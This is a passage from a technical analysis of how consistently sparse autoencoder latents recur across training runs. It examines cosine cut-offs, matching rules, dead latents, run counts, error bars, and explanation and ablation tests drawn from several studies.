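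This is a sensible check against false matches, because a latent that gets different partners from the two matchings probably has no real counterpart. But 0.8 or 0.9 would exclude at least as many of those latents, so the criterion sets a lower limit for the cut-off and doesn't justify choosing 0.7 over a higher value. It also doesn't measure how many real matches the cut-off rejects. Pairs on which the two matchings agreed had an average similarity of only 0.72, so many of them must be near or below the cut-off. Two unrelated latents would rarely be paired in both matchings by chance, although tied initialisation makes this more likely, so some of the rejected pairs may be real but imperfect matches.

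EleutherAI checked the threshold only on its Pythia-160M SAEs. Other researchers have since used it on other models and on decoder vectors alone, and Peng and colleagues used it on correlations between activations. The 99% figure does not apply to activation correlations, which can be much lower or higher than the cosine similarity of the same pair of latents.

### One peak or two

The effect of the exact threshold depends on the distribution of the matched cosines. Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 removes only the latents whose cosines lie between the two values. If few do, the fraction called shared barely changes.

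Consider two made-up pairs of runs, both with a mean matched cosine of 0.6. In the first, half of the latents have cosines around 0.9 (standard deviation 0.05) and half around 0.3 (standard deviation 0.1). In the second, all latents belong to one group around 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.15. If each group follows a normal distribution, the shared fractions are:

| Cut-off | Two groups | One group |
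|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51% | 75% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 49% | 9% |

When the similarity scores form two groups, any reasonable cut-off gives the same shared fraction, so a reader can interpret "half of the latents are shared" without knowing the cut-off. If there is only one group, the fraction ranges from 9% to 75% and mostly reflects the choice of cut-off. Changing the cut-off can even reverse a comparison, since the pair of runs with more overlap at 0.5 has less at 0.7.

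Paulo and Belrose use a shared fraction because their similarity distribution has two peaks. In Song and colleagues' counts for a TopK SAE on Pythia-160M, the shared fraction also changes little over part of the threshold range, rising only from 83% to 92% if the threshold is lowered from 0.58 to 0.34. The counts group all similarities above 0.58 together, however, so they don't show whether the fraction is equally stable around 0.7.

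Some latents in Paulo and Belrose's SAEs may also fall between the two peaks. If the gap between EleutherAI's 53% and the paper's 42% comes from averaging the encoder and decoder cosines, about 3,600 latents have one cosine above 0.7 and the other below it. The two peaks make the shared fraction less sensitive to the cut-off, but it could still change by 11 percentage points depending on how a researcher applies the cut-off.

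*PhysSAE* is closer to the second kind. It lists cut-offs of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 in its method section and reports the shares for 0.7 and 0.9 in its results. On average across six differential equations, 1.5% of latents had a matched cosine above 0.7 and 0.2% had one above 0.9, or about eight latents and one latent in an SAE with 512. The median was 0.33 and the mean 0.35, so the distribution looks like a single group at low similarity with a thin tail. A cut-off of 0.33 would count half of the latents as shared.

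Given these shares, the mean of 0.35 cannot come from about a third of the latents recurring exactly and the rest not at all. The latents could still be either weakly related or unrelated. The networks in *PhysSAE* have 128-dimensional hidden layers, where 512 random latents would have an average nearest-neighbour cosine of about 0.27. If the decoder vectors effectively occupied only about 70 of those dimensions, chance alone would give 0.35. That is plausible because the hidden layer is a function of just two inputs, position and time.

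### Moving the cut-off across SAE types

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* tests whether its conclusions survive a different cut-off. It trains several types of SAE with 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2, then varies the cosine that counts as a match and recomputes the shares of stable and unstable latents. A stable latent has a match in at least 95% of the other runs, an unstable one in at most 5%. These are the shares at 0.7 for SAEs with similar numbers of active latents per token:

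| SAE type | Active latents | Stable | Unstable | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 81.0% | 0.3% | 18.7% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 71.6% | 2.8% | 25.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 62.0% | 3.4% | 34.6% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 52.3% | 9.7% | 38.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 52.2% | 9.8% | 38.0% |

JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate activation threshold for each latent, and HierarchicalTopK SAEs learn to reconstruct well at several sparsity levels with one dictionary.

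As the cut-off rises, the stable share falls and the unstable share grows for every type, because a stricter cut-off can only remove matches. The order of the types stayed the same, although the made-up example shows that it can change with the cut-off. ReLU SAEs were the most stable throughout, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs remained nearly identical, and JumpReLU SAEs stayed between them. The conclusion that ReLU SAEs agree more across seeds than TopK SAEs therefore doesn't depend on setting the cut-off at 0.7, at least on this layer of GPT-2.

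The sizes of the groups depend on the similarity threshold, as the paper acknowledges. Over a third of the TopK latents are neither stable nor unstable at 0.7, and some of these probably have typical cosines near the threshold. Suppose a latent's best cosine varies from run to run around 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.05. At a threshold of 0.6, it has a match in nearly every run and counts as stable. At 0.7, the same latent has a match in 84% of runs and counts as neither. At 0.85, it has a match in 2% of runs and counts as unstable.

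The number of active latents can affect the stable share as much as the SAE type does. A TopK SAE with 32 active latents had a stable share of 61.9%, almost the same as the 62.4% of a JumpReLU SAE with 29. The gap between the two types in the table appears only at higher numbers of active latents, so a ranking of SAE types that holds at every cut-off may not hold at every sparsity level.

### SAEs trained on a random transformer

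A random-vector baseline shows how often two unrelated dictionaries match by chance. But two runs could also agree because of how SAEs train, regardless of what the language model has learned. To test for this, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* repeats its SAE training on a GPT-2 with random weights, keeping the architecture and SAE settings the same. The paper calls this a "dead-salmon" baseline, after a brain-imaging study that found apparent activity in a dead salmon.

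The stable share collapsed on the random model, leaving most latents unstable. On the trained model, a large stable group remained across a wide range of cut-offs. The separation therefore doesn't depend on choosing exactly 0.7, although it must disappear at extreme cut-offs. With 16,384 latents in 768 dimensions, nearly every latent would have a match by chance at 0.1, and almost none would at 0.99, whichever model the SAEs were trained on.

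This result partly addresses the concern that two runs agree only because they share a training method, since latents produced by the method alone should also have recurred on the random GPT-2. The control can't detect a bias that depends on the structure of trained activations. For example, if two features always occur together in a trained model, every run may merge them into the same latent, and a random model may have no such pair.

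The control could also help choose a cut-off. Instead of adopting 0.7, a researcher could train SAEs on both the real model and a randomly initialised copy, plot the share of latents matched at each cut-off for both, and use a value at which the random copy has few matches. This requires extra training runs but bases the cut-off on the model and SAE being studied.

Plausible explanations don't provide the same protection. SAEs on the random GPT-2 could still score highly when a language model described their latents and used the descriptions to predict where each latent would be active.

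### Matches without a rival

A latent can have several candidates that pass the cut-off, so Peng and colleagues compare two ways of counting matches. They link every pair of latents whose cosine similarity reaches the cut-off. A maximum matching is the largest set of links that uses no latent twice. An exclusive matching keeps only links between two latents that have no other link.

In the three-by-three example from the discussion of pairing rules, A1 and B1 had a similarity of 0.95, A2 and B1 had 0.90, and A1 and B2 had 0.72. No other pair exceeded 0.30.

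| Cut-off | Links | Maximum matching | Exclusive matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | A1–B1, A2–B1, A1–B2 | 2 pairs | 0 pairs |
| 0.80 | A1–B1, A2–B1 | 1 pair | 0 pairs |
| 0.92 | A1–B1 | 1 pair | 1 pair |

At 0.7, two of the three latents in each run have a match under the first count, but none do under the second, exclusive count. The exclusive count can rise when the cut-off becomes stricter, because a higher cut-off removes competing matches too. The exclusive share at 0.8 can therefore be higher or lower than the share at 0.7.

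The exclusive rule suits a researcher who wants to copy an explanation from one run to another and must know which latent should receive it. It is too strict for testing whether a feature recurs at all. If run B learned two near-copies of a latent in run A, that latent would have two links and count as unmatched, even though its feature appears in both runs.

Peng and colleagues applied both rules to SAEs with 16,384 latents, trained on embeddings of different sets of texts. At a cut-off of 0.7, between 26% and 59% of latents had a match under the maximum rule, and between 25% and 57% under the exclusive rule, depending on the pair of training sets and the embedding model. Two nearly perpendicular latents can both match the same third latent at this cut-off, but this had little effect on the totals because few latents in these SAEs seem to have a second candidate above 0.7.

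The same test on principal components used the absolute cosine. At most 15% of the components matched between training sets under either rule, and the median share under the maximum rule was 1%. If similar texts alone produced similar directions, the components should have matched more often. The test varies the training data instead of only the seed, so its shares do not estimate seed-to-seed overlap.

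### How 0.80, 42% and 30% fit together

A reader who sees Song and colleagues' mean correlation coefficient between runs of 0.80 next to Paulo and Belrose's shared fractions of 42% and 30% might conclude that one team made a mistake. But the figures measure different things on different SAEs:

| | 0.80 | 42% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistic | mean | share at 0.7 or more | share at 0.7 or more |
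| Vectors | decoder only | encoder and decoder | encoder and decoder |
| Model | Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B | Pythia-160M | Llama 3 8B |
| Activations | layers 8 and 12 | output of the sixth feedforward layer | output of a feedforward layer |
| Latents | 16,384 and 65,536 | 32,768 | 131,000 |
| SAE type | TopK | TopK | TopK |

A mean sets only a lower limit on the share. If a share $h$ of the latents reaches 0.7, those latents have cosines of at most 1 and the rest have cosines below 0.7, so

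$$\text{mean} \le 0.7 + 0.3h .$$

For the Pythia-160M mean of 0.818, $h$ must be at least 39%. If the two runs for which Song and colleagues count pairs by cosine range have the average score, those counts narrow $h$ to between 54% and 83%. A decoder-only share of that size is not unusual. In the main experiment of *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, also with 16,384 latents, a latent had a match in 75% of the other runs on average. This is equivalent to the average pair of runs sharing 75% of its latents.

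The encoder requirement could account for most of the rest. In the weight-regularization study, about 70% of the decoder matches on Pythia-70M also met the two-sided rule when training included a penalty on squared weights. At that rate, a decoder-only share of 60%, which is consistent with Song and colleagues' data, would become 42%. The rate varied widely between SAEs, so this calculation shows only that the figures are compatible.

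The SAEs probably differ in real agreement too. The average similarity for Paulo and Belrose's Pythia-160M SAEs is at most 0.72, the average for pairs on which the encoder and decoder matchings agreed. It would be about 0.60 if the matchings agreed for 70% of latents. These averages seem to combine encoder and decoder cosines, so the decoder mean alone may be higher, but it would have to be considerably higher to reach 0.82.

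Dictionary size is one likely cause of the difference between studies. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on gemini-embedding-2 with different seeds and found decoder matches at a similarity threshold of 0.7 for 91.8% of latents in SAEs with 512 latents, 87.0% with 4,096, and 54.5% with 32,768. The largest SAEs also had twice as many active latents, which tends to lower overlap. Paulo and Belrose's Pythia SAEs have twice as many latents as those of Song and colleagues, and their Llama SAEs have eight times as many.

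The choice of sparsity level probably widens the gap. Song and colleagues' score for TopK on Pythia-160M comes from the sparsest of the six levels they tried. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, raising the number of active latents in a TopK SAE from 32 to 80 lowered the stable share from 61.9% to 49.9%.

The difference in training length, however, probably narrowed the gap. Paulo and Belrose trained on 8 billion tokens and Song and colleagues on 500 million, and longer training usually increases overlap. The effect of the layer is unclear, because it varied between models in Paulo and Belrose's tests.

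The 42% and 30% figures are easier to compare because they use the same rule. Paulo and Belrose found that, within a single language model, overlap falls as the number of latents grows, which probably explains part of the drop. The Llama SAEs were also trained on a different language model and different text, so the 12-point difference does not measure the effect of size alone.

Song and colleagues attribute the 30% to standard SAEs, which makes the comparison more misleading because it suggests that moving from a ReLU to a TopK design raised agreement from 30% to 0.80. All three figures come from TopK SAEs. The wording of the first version of Paulo and Belrose's paper may have caused the error. That version reports much lower overlap for "the Llama 8B SAEs" directly after a sentence about standard and Gated SAEs. The published version has "Llama 8B TopK SAEs" instead.

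## Which latents are counted and over how many runs

The 42% and 30% are shares of all the latents in a run, including any that never activate. Leaving out the inactive latents changes the denominator and therefore the percentage. The percentage also depends on the number of runs compared, because a latent with no match in a second run may still have one in a third.

### Dead latents in the denominator

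If a TopK SAE never selects a latent, the reconstruction loss gives that latent no training signal, and its decoder vector stays at its random starting point. Two runs with different seeds then have unrelated dead vectors, which match only at the chance level $s_0$. If a share $q$ of the latents is dead and the live ones have a mean similarity of $m$, the mean over all latents is

$$(1-q)\,m + q\,s_0 .$$

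With $m = 0.80$, $s_0 = 0.14$ and $q = 0.3$, the mean drops to 0.60. If 60% of live latents are shared, that is 42% of all latents. For two runs with the same seed, both figures would instead be too high, since the dead vectors would be identical and count as perfect matches.

The usual way to find dead latents is to record which ones activate on a sample of text, but the result depends on the size of the sample. A latent that activates on one token in a million has a 37% chance of not activating in a million tokens and a 90% chance of not activating in 100,000. During training, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* marks a latent as dead after 20 batches without an activation, or about 164,000 tokens. It uses this rule only to give such latents an extra training signal, which rewards them for reconstructing what the active latents miss. The rule would be too strict as a filter for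 overlap figures, because a latent that activates on five tokens per million has a 44% chance of not activating in that many tokens.

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* counts a latent as live if the cosine between its encoder and decoder vectors is above 0.1, which can be checked without running the autoencoder on text. This filter removes latents whose encoder or decoder vector has shrunk to zero, and latents whose two vectors are almost perpendicular. The paper reports that these cosines form two distinct groups, so the exact cut-off matters little.

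However, the filter can miss latents that never activate. Under tied initialisation, a latent that training never changes keeps its initial cosine of 1 and counts as live. A weight penalty shrinks the encoder vector of an unused latent towards zero until the filter removes the latent. The filter may therefore remove unused latents from the penalised SAEs but keep them in the others.

On the MNIST images, the choice of denominator moves the strictly shared fraction (matches under the two-sided rule) in both directions:

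| Initialisation | Weight penalty | Share of all latents | Share of live latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied | none | 1.74% | 1.74% |
| Tied | L1 | 14.07% | 14.10% |
| Tied | L2 | 12.54% | 22.50% |
| Untied | L1 | 3.21% | 0.60% |
| Untied | L2 | 4.91% | 2.90% |

With tied initialisation and an L2 penalty, the proportion of shared latents nearly doubles when only live latents are counted. If both figures come from the same matching, at most 56% of the 1,568 latents can be live, because the shared live latents are a subset of all shared latents.

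With untied initialisation, the share falls, and the paper doesn't explain why. The fall means the filter must be discarding latents that do have matches. Under the L1 penalty, about 50 latents were shared, but at most nine of them can have been live. The two-sided rule never compares a latent's own two vectors, so a latent can pass even if they are unrelated. Some of these matches may also be between latents whose vectors have shrunk almost to zero, because cosine similarity ignores length.

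### A larger share of fewer latents

The same study's main result on a language model, a rise from under 2% to about 35% on Pythia-70M, depends heavily on the denominator. The abstract describes it as a rise in the fraction of features shared, but the percentages are of live latents. At $k = 40$, there were 16,384 live latents without the L2 penalty and 1,699 with it.

| | No penalty | L2 penalty |
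|---|---|---|
| Live latents | 16,384 | 1,699 |
| Shared, as a share of live latents | under 2% | about 35% |
| Shared latents | under 330 | about 600 |
| Shared, as a share of all 16,384 | under 2% | about 3.6% |

The 35% must be a share of live latents, because 35% of all latents would be about 5,700, more than three times the number still live. The penalty therefore raised the shared fraction of live latents more than seventeenfold, but the number of shared latents may have risen by as little as a factor of 1.8. The count of 600 is approximate, because the 35% summarises several sparsity levels and the 1,699 comes from one. The paper reports the highest shared fraction at $k = 40$, so the true count there may be somewhat higher.

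The share and the number of recurring latents are both legitimate measures. A live latent from the penalised SAE has a one in three chance of recurring, compared with one in fifty for a latent from the unpenalised SAE, but the gain in the number of reproducible latents is much smaller. Unused latents in the unpenalised SAE could explain only part of the gap between the percentages. Even if nine tenths of its 16,384 latents never activated, excluding them would raise its share to no more than 20%.

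The comparison also confounds the effect of the penalty with that of dictionary size, since overlap usually falls as the number of latents grows. The paper suggests that an unpenalised SAE with about 1,500 latents would probably learn largely the same features, but leaves that test to future work. A fair comparison would give both SAEs the same number of live latents.

### Similarity by firing frequency

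Many latents that are not dead still activate rarely. Song and colleagues group the latents of a TopK SAE on Pythia-160M by how often they activate, and give the mean cosine between matched decoder vectors for each group. The last column below shows each group's estimated share of the SAE's total activity, calculated from the geometric midpoint of its frequency range.

| Activations per million tokens | Latents | Mean similarity | Estimated share of all activations |
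|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.514 | under 0.01% |
| 2.4–54.1 | 2,542 | 0.742 | 0.1% |
| 54.1–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.837 | 10% |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.888 | 75% |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.964 | 15% |

The groups contain 16,263 latents, 121 fewer than the SAE has. The missing ones probably never activated on the sample, so dead latents hardly affect this SAE's score.

The mean similarity over all latents, which is the average used in PW-MCC, is 0.83. This mean gives a latent that activates once in a million tokens the same weight as one that activates on every tenth token. Weighting latents by how often they activate raises the mean to about 0.89. That estimate is rough, because the midpoints imply 27 active latents per token and the SAE probably has 20. Dropping every latent that activates on fewer than 54 tokens per million raises the unweighted mean to 0.85.

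The plain average suits someone who wants to reuse explanations, since each latent needs one explanation however often it activates. The weighted average describes the latents active on a typical token, and it can be high even when many rare latents have no match. In this SAE, the two rarest groups contain 16% of the latents but produce only 0.1% of the activations, so the weighted average would barely change if none of them had a match.

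Similarity also varies widely within each group. In the second-rarest group, it has a mean of 0.742 and a standard deviation of 0.295, so many rare latents must have close counterparts and others almost none. Researchers therefore can't predict from frequency alone whether a particular latent will recur.

Part of such a trend can come from how the pairs are grouped. In a similar plot for synthetic data, Song and colleagues group each pair by the lower of its two latents' frequencies. When the matching joins two unrelated latents, the lower of their frequencies tends to be low, so poor matches collect among the rare pairs. If they grouped the Pythia latents the same way, the table exaggerates the effect of frequency. Grouping pairs by their latent's frequency in one fixed run avoids this.

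Paulo and Belrose use one fixed run and count activations over 10 million tokens. The latents that activated most often had counterparts in all eight of their other runs, and the rarest had none. But many latents without a counterpart activated more often, on average, than those found in every run. For these SAEs, a frequency-weighted average could therefore be lower than the plain one. EleutherAI's blog post suggests that the frequent latents without matches come from feature splitting and absorption, in which a specific latent covers some of the tokens that a general one otherwise would, and that this happens differently in each run.

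### Latents found in only one of nine runs

With more than two runs, one can count the latents that have a match in at least one other run, or only those that have a match in every other run. Adding runs can only raise the first count and lower the second, so neither is comparable between studies with different numbers of runs.

Paulo and Belrose counted the latents without a match in any other run. To see how the count changes with the number of runs, they took every subset of $k$ of their nine SAEs, for $k$ from 2 to 9. Each run in a subset served once as the base, and they computed the share of its latents that had no match in any of the other $k-1$ runs. They then averaged these shares. The average covers 630 shares for $k = 5$ (126 subsets with five bases each) but only nine for $k = 9$, where there is one subset.

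About 58% of latents had no match in one other run, and about 35% had no match in any of eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of a match in each run, only $0.58^8$, or 1.3%, would have no match in any of the eight. Latents must therefore differ widely in how likely they are to recur. If the 35% almost never recur, the other 65% must have a match in about two thirds of the other runs for the overall rate to be 42%.

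In EleutherAI's earlier post, where the two-run overlap was higher at 53%, adding a third run reduced the share of latents without a match from 47% to 35%. If every latent had the same chance of recurring in each new run, the share would have fallen to 22%. Most of the latents that the first run shared with the second also appeared in the third, as one would expect if some latents recur reliably and others hardly at all.

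Paulo and Belrose fitted a curve to the share of latents without a match as $k$ grows. A power law with a constant added fitted much better than one without, and they concluded that some latents will never have a match. Nine runs are too few to establish this. A latent with a 5% chance of recurring in each run has a 66% chance of having no match in the other eight, so the 35% probably includes latents that would recur with enough runs.

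### Reappearance probability

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* estimates that chance for each latent of its anchor run, as the share of the $N$ other runs that contain a close decoder vector:

$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(d_i^{(0)}, d_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big\},$$

where $d_i^{(0)}$ is decoder vector $i$ of the anchor, $d_j^{(k)}$ is decoder vector $j$ of run $k$, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For a fixed anchor latent, the other runs are independent trials, so the number of matches follows a binomial distribution. With $N = 95$, the standard error of $\hat p_i$ is at most 0.05.

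Under the paper's cut-offs of 95% and 5%, a stable latent has a match in at least 91 of the 95 other runs, and an unstable latent has a match in at most four.

The 96 TopK SAEs of the main experiment, trained on layer 7 of GPT-2, support several very different summaries:

| Summary | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean reappearance probability | about 0.75 |
| Stable latents | 52.2% |
| Unstable latents | 9.8% |
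| Latents that are neither | 38.0% |
| Stable share of the latents active on an average token | about 59% |
| Unstable share of the latents active on an average token | about 5% |

The last two rows are estimates based on average firing frequencies, which are 0.44% of tokens for stable latents and 0.18% for unstable ones. A paper could accurately report that an average run shares 75% of its latents with another, that only about half of latents are reproducible, or that only a tenth of latents are not reproducible.

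Like a mean cosine, the 0.75 doesn't determine how the latents are spread. In the GPT-2 SAEs, the latents that are neither stable nor unstable have an average reappearance probability of about 0.6, and many are close to the boundary. Among latents with good automatic explanations, 6,547 had a probability of at least 0.95 and another 1,053 were between 0.90 and 0.95.

Stable and unstable shares can also give opposite answers to the same question. The paper trained SAEs of three sizes on several models, and these are the results for layer 7 of two of them:

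| Model | Latents | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 16,384 | 44.7% | 8.0% |
| GPT-2 | 32,768 | 44.0% | 6.6% |
| GPT-2 | 65,536 | 43.2% | 5.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 65.3% | 4.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32,768 | 64.7% | 2.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 65,536 | 58.8% | 2.1% |

Larger dictionaries have smaller shares of both stable and unstable latents, and a larger share that recur only some of the time. Agreement between runs therefore appears to fall with dictionary size if one reports the stable share, but to rise if one reports the unstable share. The choice of share also affects conclusions about training length. As training grew from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share levelled off at about 8%, but the stable share was still rising slowly.

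The GPT-2 row for 16,384 latents appears to describe the same setting as the main experiment, yet it has 44.7% stable latents rather than 52.2% and 8.0% unstable rather than 9.8%. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Its layer-by-layer plot uses 21 runs instead of 96, and if the table does too, one might suspect the smaller number of runs. But using fewer runs should have the opposite effect, because the estimates become noisier and more latents reach the extremes by luck. The table below gives the chance that a latent counts as stable under the 0.95 rule, given its true reappearance probability:

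| True probability | 3 runs | 9 runs | 21 runs | 96 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 64% | 17% | 7% | under 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 81% | 43% | 39% | 3% |
| 0.95 | 90% | 66% | 74% | 48% |
| 0.99 | 98% | 92% | 98% | 99.7% |

With three runs, the rule requires a match in both other runs, and most latents that recur only 80% of the time pass it, but with 96 runs almost none do. The stable share will therefore usually be higher with three seeds than with 96, even for identical SAEs. The mean reappearance probability doesn't have this bias, because chance errors in individual latents cancel out.

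### Error bars for pairwise scores

Nine runs give 36 pairwise scores, but these are not 36 independent measurements. If one run happens to end up with an unusual dictionary, all eight scores that involve it fall together. A simple model shows how much this matters. Write the score of runs $a$ and $b$ as

$$s_{ab} = \mu + g_a + g_b + h_{ab},$$

where $\mu$ is the expected score, $g_a$ is the effect of run $a$ on all its scores, and $h_{ab}$ is what remains for that particular pair. If these effects are independent, with variances $\sigma_g^2$ and $\sigma_h^2$, the mean score over all pairs of $R$ runs has variance

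$$\frac{4\sigma_g^2}{R} + \frac{2\sigma_h^2}{R(R-1)} .$$

The first term falls only as the number of runs increases. The usual standard error, which is the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of pairs, ignores this. If $\sigma_g$ and $\sigma_h$ are both 0.01 and there are nine runs, the usual standard error is about 0.003, but the correct value is 0.007. If the run effects account for all the variation, the usual standard error is too small by a factor of about $\sqrt{R+1}$, which is 2 for three runs, 3.2 for nine and almost 10 for 96.

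A jackknife over runs avoids the problem. One leaves out each run in turn, computes the mean $m_{(r)}$ of the scores that remain, and estimates the variance of the overall mean as

$$\frac{R-1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\big(m_{(r)} - \bar m\big)^2 ,$$

where $\bar m$ is the average of the $m_{(r)}$. With only three runs, each $m_{(r)}$ is a single pairwise score, and the estimate is itself very uncertain. Printing the three scores is more informative than an error bar.

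Averaging over subsets doesn't add independent data. The 630 shares that Paulo and Belrose average for $k = 5$ all come from the same nine SAEs. Averaging smooths the curve, but a different set of nine SAEs could still shift the whole curve.

The unit of replication is the run, not the latent. If the similarities of 16,384 latents have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error computed over latents is only 0.0016, but all of them come from the same two runs. The standard deviations in the table by Song and colleagues, such as 0.295 for rare latents, measure how much latents differ from one another, not how much the group's mean would change with new seeds.

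*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* repeats its main analysis with five anchor runs and computes its error bars from the variation between them. The error bars show how much the result depends on the choice of anchor, but the analysis compares every anchor with almost the same set of other runs. This probably matters little with 96 runs, but with five or ten it could make the error bars too short.

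Error bars also reflect only the variation caused by whatever differs between runs. The SAEs in this study, like those of Paulo and Belrose, differ only in their initial weights, so both sets of figures estimate how often a latent would recur with new initial weights. To estimate how often it would recur with a new sample of text as well, the data would also have to change between runs.

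## Testing matches against explanations, behaviour and subspaces

Cosines, correlations and shared fractions measure how much two latents resemble each other. Several studies test whether matched latents also respond to the same concept and have the same effect on the model. Others test whether an unmatched latent represents something the second run missed or something it divided differently among its latents.

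### Explanations of matched pairs

Song and colleagues took matched latents from two runs of a TopK SAE on Pythia-160M and used an automated pipeline to write an explanation of each one. A language model then rated how similar the two explanations in each pair were, from 1 to 10. The table gives the average rating of 20 pairs from each range of decoder cosine.

| Cosine between matched decoder vectors | Mean similarity of explanations |
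|---|---|
| 0.065–0.113 | 1.71 |
| 0.113–0.195 | 2.19 |
| 0.195–0.336 | 3.27 |
| 0.336–0.580 | 4.12 |
| 0.580–1.000 | 8.28 |

The rating rises at every step and doubles between the last two ranges, so decoder cosine predicts whether an explanation carries over. But the test doesn't show how high the cosine must be for an explanation to carry over. The pairs in the top range have a mean cosine of about 0.91, so probably few of the 20 rated pairs were near the usual threshold of 0.7.

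The average also doesn't show how the ratings are spread. A mean of 8.28 could come from 20 pairs rated about 8, or from 16 pairs rated 10 and four rated between 1 and 2. In the second case, a fifth of the explanations would be wrong for the matched latent. Bad explanations can also lower the ratings, because if the pipeline misdescribes one latent, the two descriptions will differ even when both latents represent the same concept. One could measure this effect by explaining the same latent twice from different texts and rating how well the two explanations agree.

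*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* gives three example pairs of latents from SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, each from a different range of average cosine. In the pair from 0.8 to 1.0, both explanations describe comparative adjectives and adverbs. In the pair from 0.4 to 0.6, one latent is for medical topics and the other is for mathematical expressions and code. In the pair from 0 to 0.2, one is for the word "average" and nearby statistical expressions and the other is for mathematical formatting, which is arguably a closer match than the medical pair. One pair per range is only an illustration, but the examples show that two latents with a cosine of about 0.5 can have unrelated explanations.

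### Interpretable latents without a counterpart

A latent with low similarity to those in other runs can still be meaningful. Paulo and Belrose had Llama 3.1 70B Instruct write an explanation of each latent from 40 examples. The same model then used the explanation to judge whether each of 200 text sequences activates the latent. Half of the sequences did, so guessing would give a detection score (the share of correct judgements) of 0.5. The average score was 0.72, and a quarter of the explanations scored above 0.8. Latents that recurred in more of the nine runs had higher scores on average, but many latents found in only one run also scored high.

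| Similarity | Latent in run 1 (detection score) | Its match in run 2 (detection score) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Country names in US Supreme Court citations (0.865) | Single characters inside longer words (0.56) |
| 0.27 | Articles and common words in legal text (0.91) | Punctuation and short connecting words (0.46) |
| 0.44 | Places and institutions in legal citations (0.85) | Punctuation marks (0.49) |
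| 0.75 | Percent signs (0.95) | Percent signs (0.97) |
| 0.97 | Adverbs of frequency (0.94) | Adverbs of frequency (0.99) |

The scores of the three poor matches are close to chance, so their explanations barely help predict when those latents are active. Paulo and Belrose picked the pairs below 0.7 for this contrast, so the table shows that some interpretable latents have no counterpart, but not that such latents are common. Run 2 could also still represent country names in citations through several latents together.

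Latents that recur across runs also tend to respond to different things from those that don't. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* compares explanations of stable and unstable latents in its GPT-2 SAEs, using only explanations with a detection score above 0.7. The word "substring" appears in 38.9% of explanations for unstable latents and 11.3% for stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4.1% for unstable latents and 32.0% for stable ones. Typical unstable latents respond to words that begin with particular letters, and typical stable ones to a grammatical construction or a group of related words. GPT-5 was given 100 explanations labelled 0 or 1, without being told what the labels meant, and then classified another 100 as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy. Latents that a matching procedure counts as shared are therefore not a representative sample of the dictionary.

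These detection scores are harder to interpret than those of Paulo and Belrose. The paper describes 14 test passages per latent, two random and the rest selected using the latent's activations. A model that always answered "active" would score about 0.86, so a cut-off of 0.7 excludes few bad explanations. The high scores on the random GPT-2 also show that a good explanation cannot replace a match in another run.

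### Removing a latent and its match

Li tests whether matched latents have the same effect on a model, using the image models DINOv2 and SigLIP. The test subtracts a latent's contribution from the activations at one layer, runs the remaining layers, and records the change in the model's output, $\delta_i^A$. It then does the same for the matched latent from run B, with activations computed by run B's own encoder, which gives $\delta_{\pi(i)}^B$. The output error is

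$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta_{\pi(i)}^B - \delta_i^A \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta_i^A \rVert^2},$$

where both sums run over a set of images. A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the two effects is at most half the size of the first. If removing the match has the right effect at half strength, the error is exactly 0.25 and the pair just passes. In the opposite direction, the same pair has an error of 1 and fails, so the pass rate can depend on which run comes first.

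Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings, which differ in model, layer or dictionary size. Li then matched 128 latents from each SAE one to one with latents in each of the other four, giving 2,560 pairs per setting. The share of pairs that passed ranged from 12% to 70% across settings. The SAEs were trained on little data. The DINOv2 ones used about a million tokens from 4,000 images, repeated about 80 times. More data tends to raise the overlap between SAEs on language models, so more pairs might pass if the SAEs were trained on more images.

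The result can be related to the usual matching scores through the error at the edited layer, before any later layer has run. On one token, run A's latent contributes $z^A d^A$ and run B's contributes $z^B d^B$. Expanding the squared distance between them, adding it up over all tokens and dividing by the first latent's total gives

$$\epsilon_{\text{layer}} = 1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho .$$

Here $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ is the cosine between the two latents' activations over all tokens, and $r$ is the total size of the second latent's activations divided by that of the first. For given $c$ and $\rho$, the error is smallest when $r = c\rho$, where it equals $1 - (c\rho)^2$, so it can be 0.25 or less only if $c\rho$ is at least 0.87.

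At this tolerance, a decoder cosine of 0.7 is far too low, because the layer error is at least 0.51 even if the two latents' activations agree perfectly. Any pair with a decoder cosine between 0.7 and 0.87 passes the usual 0.7 threshold but fails this test. A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.95 also fails if its activation cosine is only 0.8, because the product of the two cosines is 0.76, which is below 0.87.

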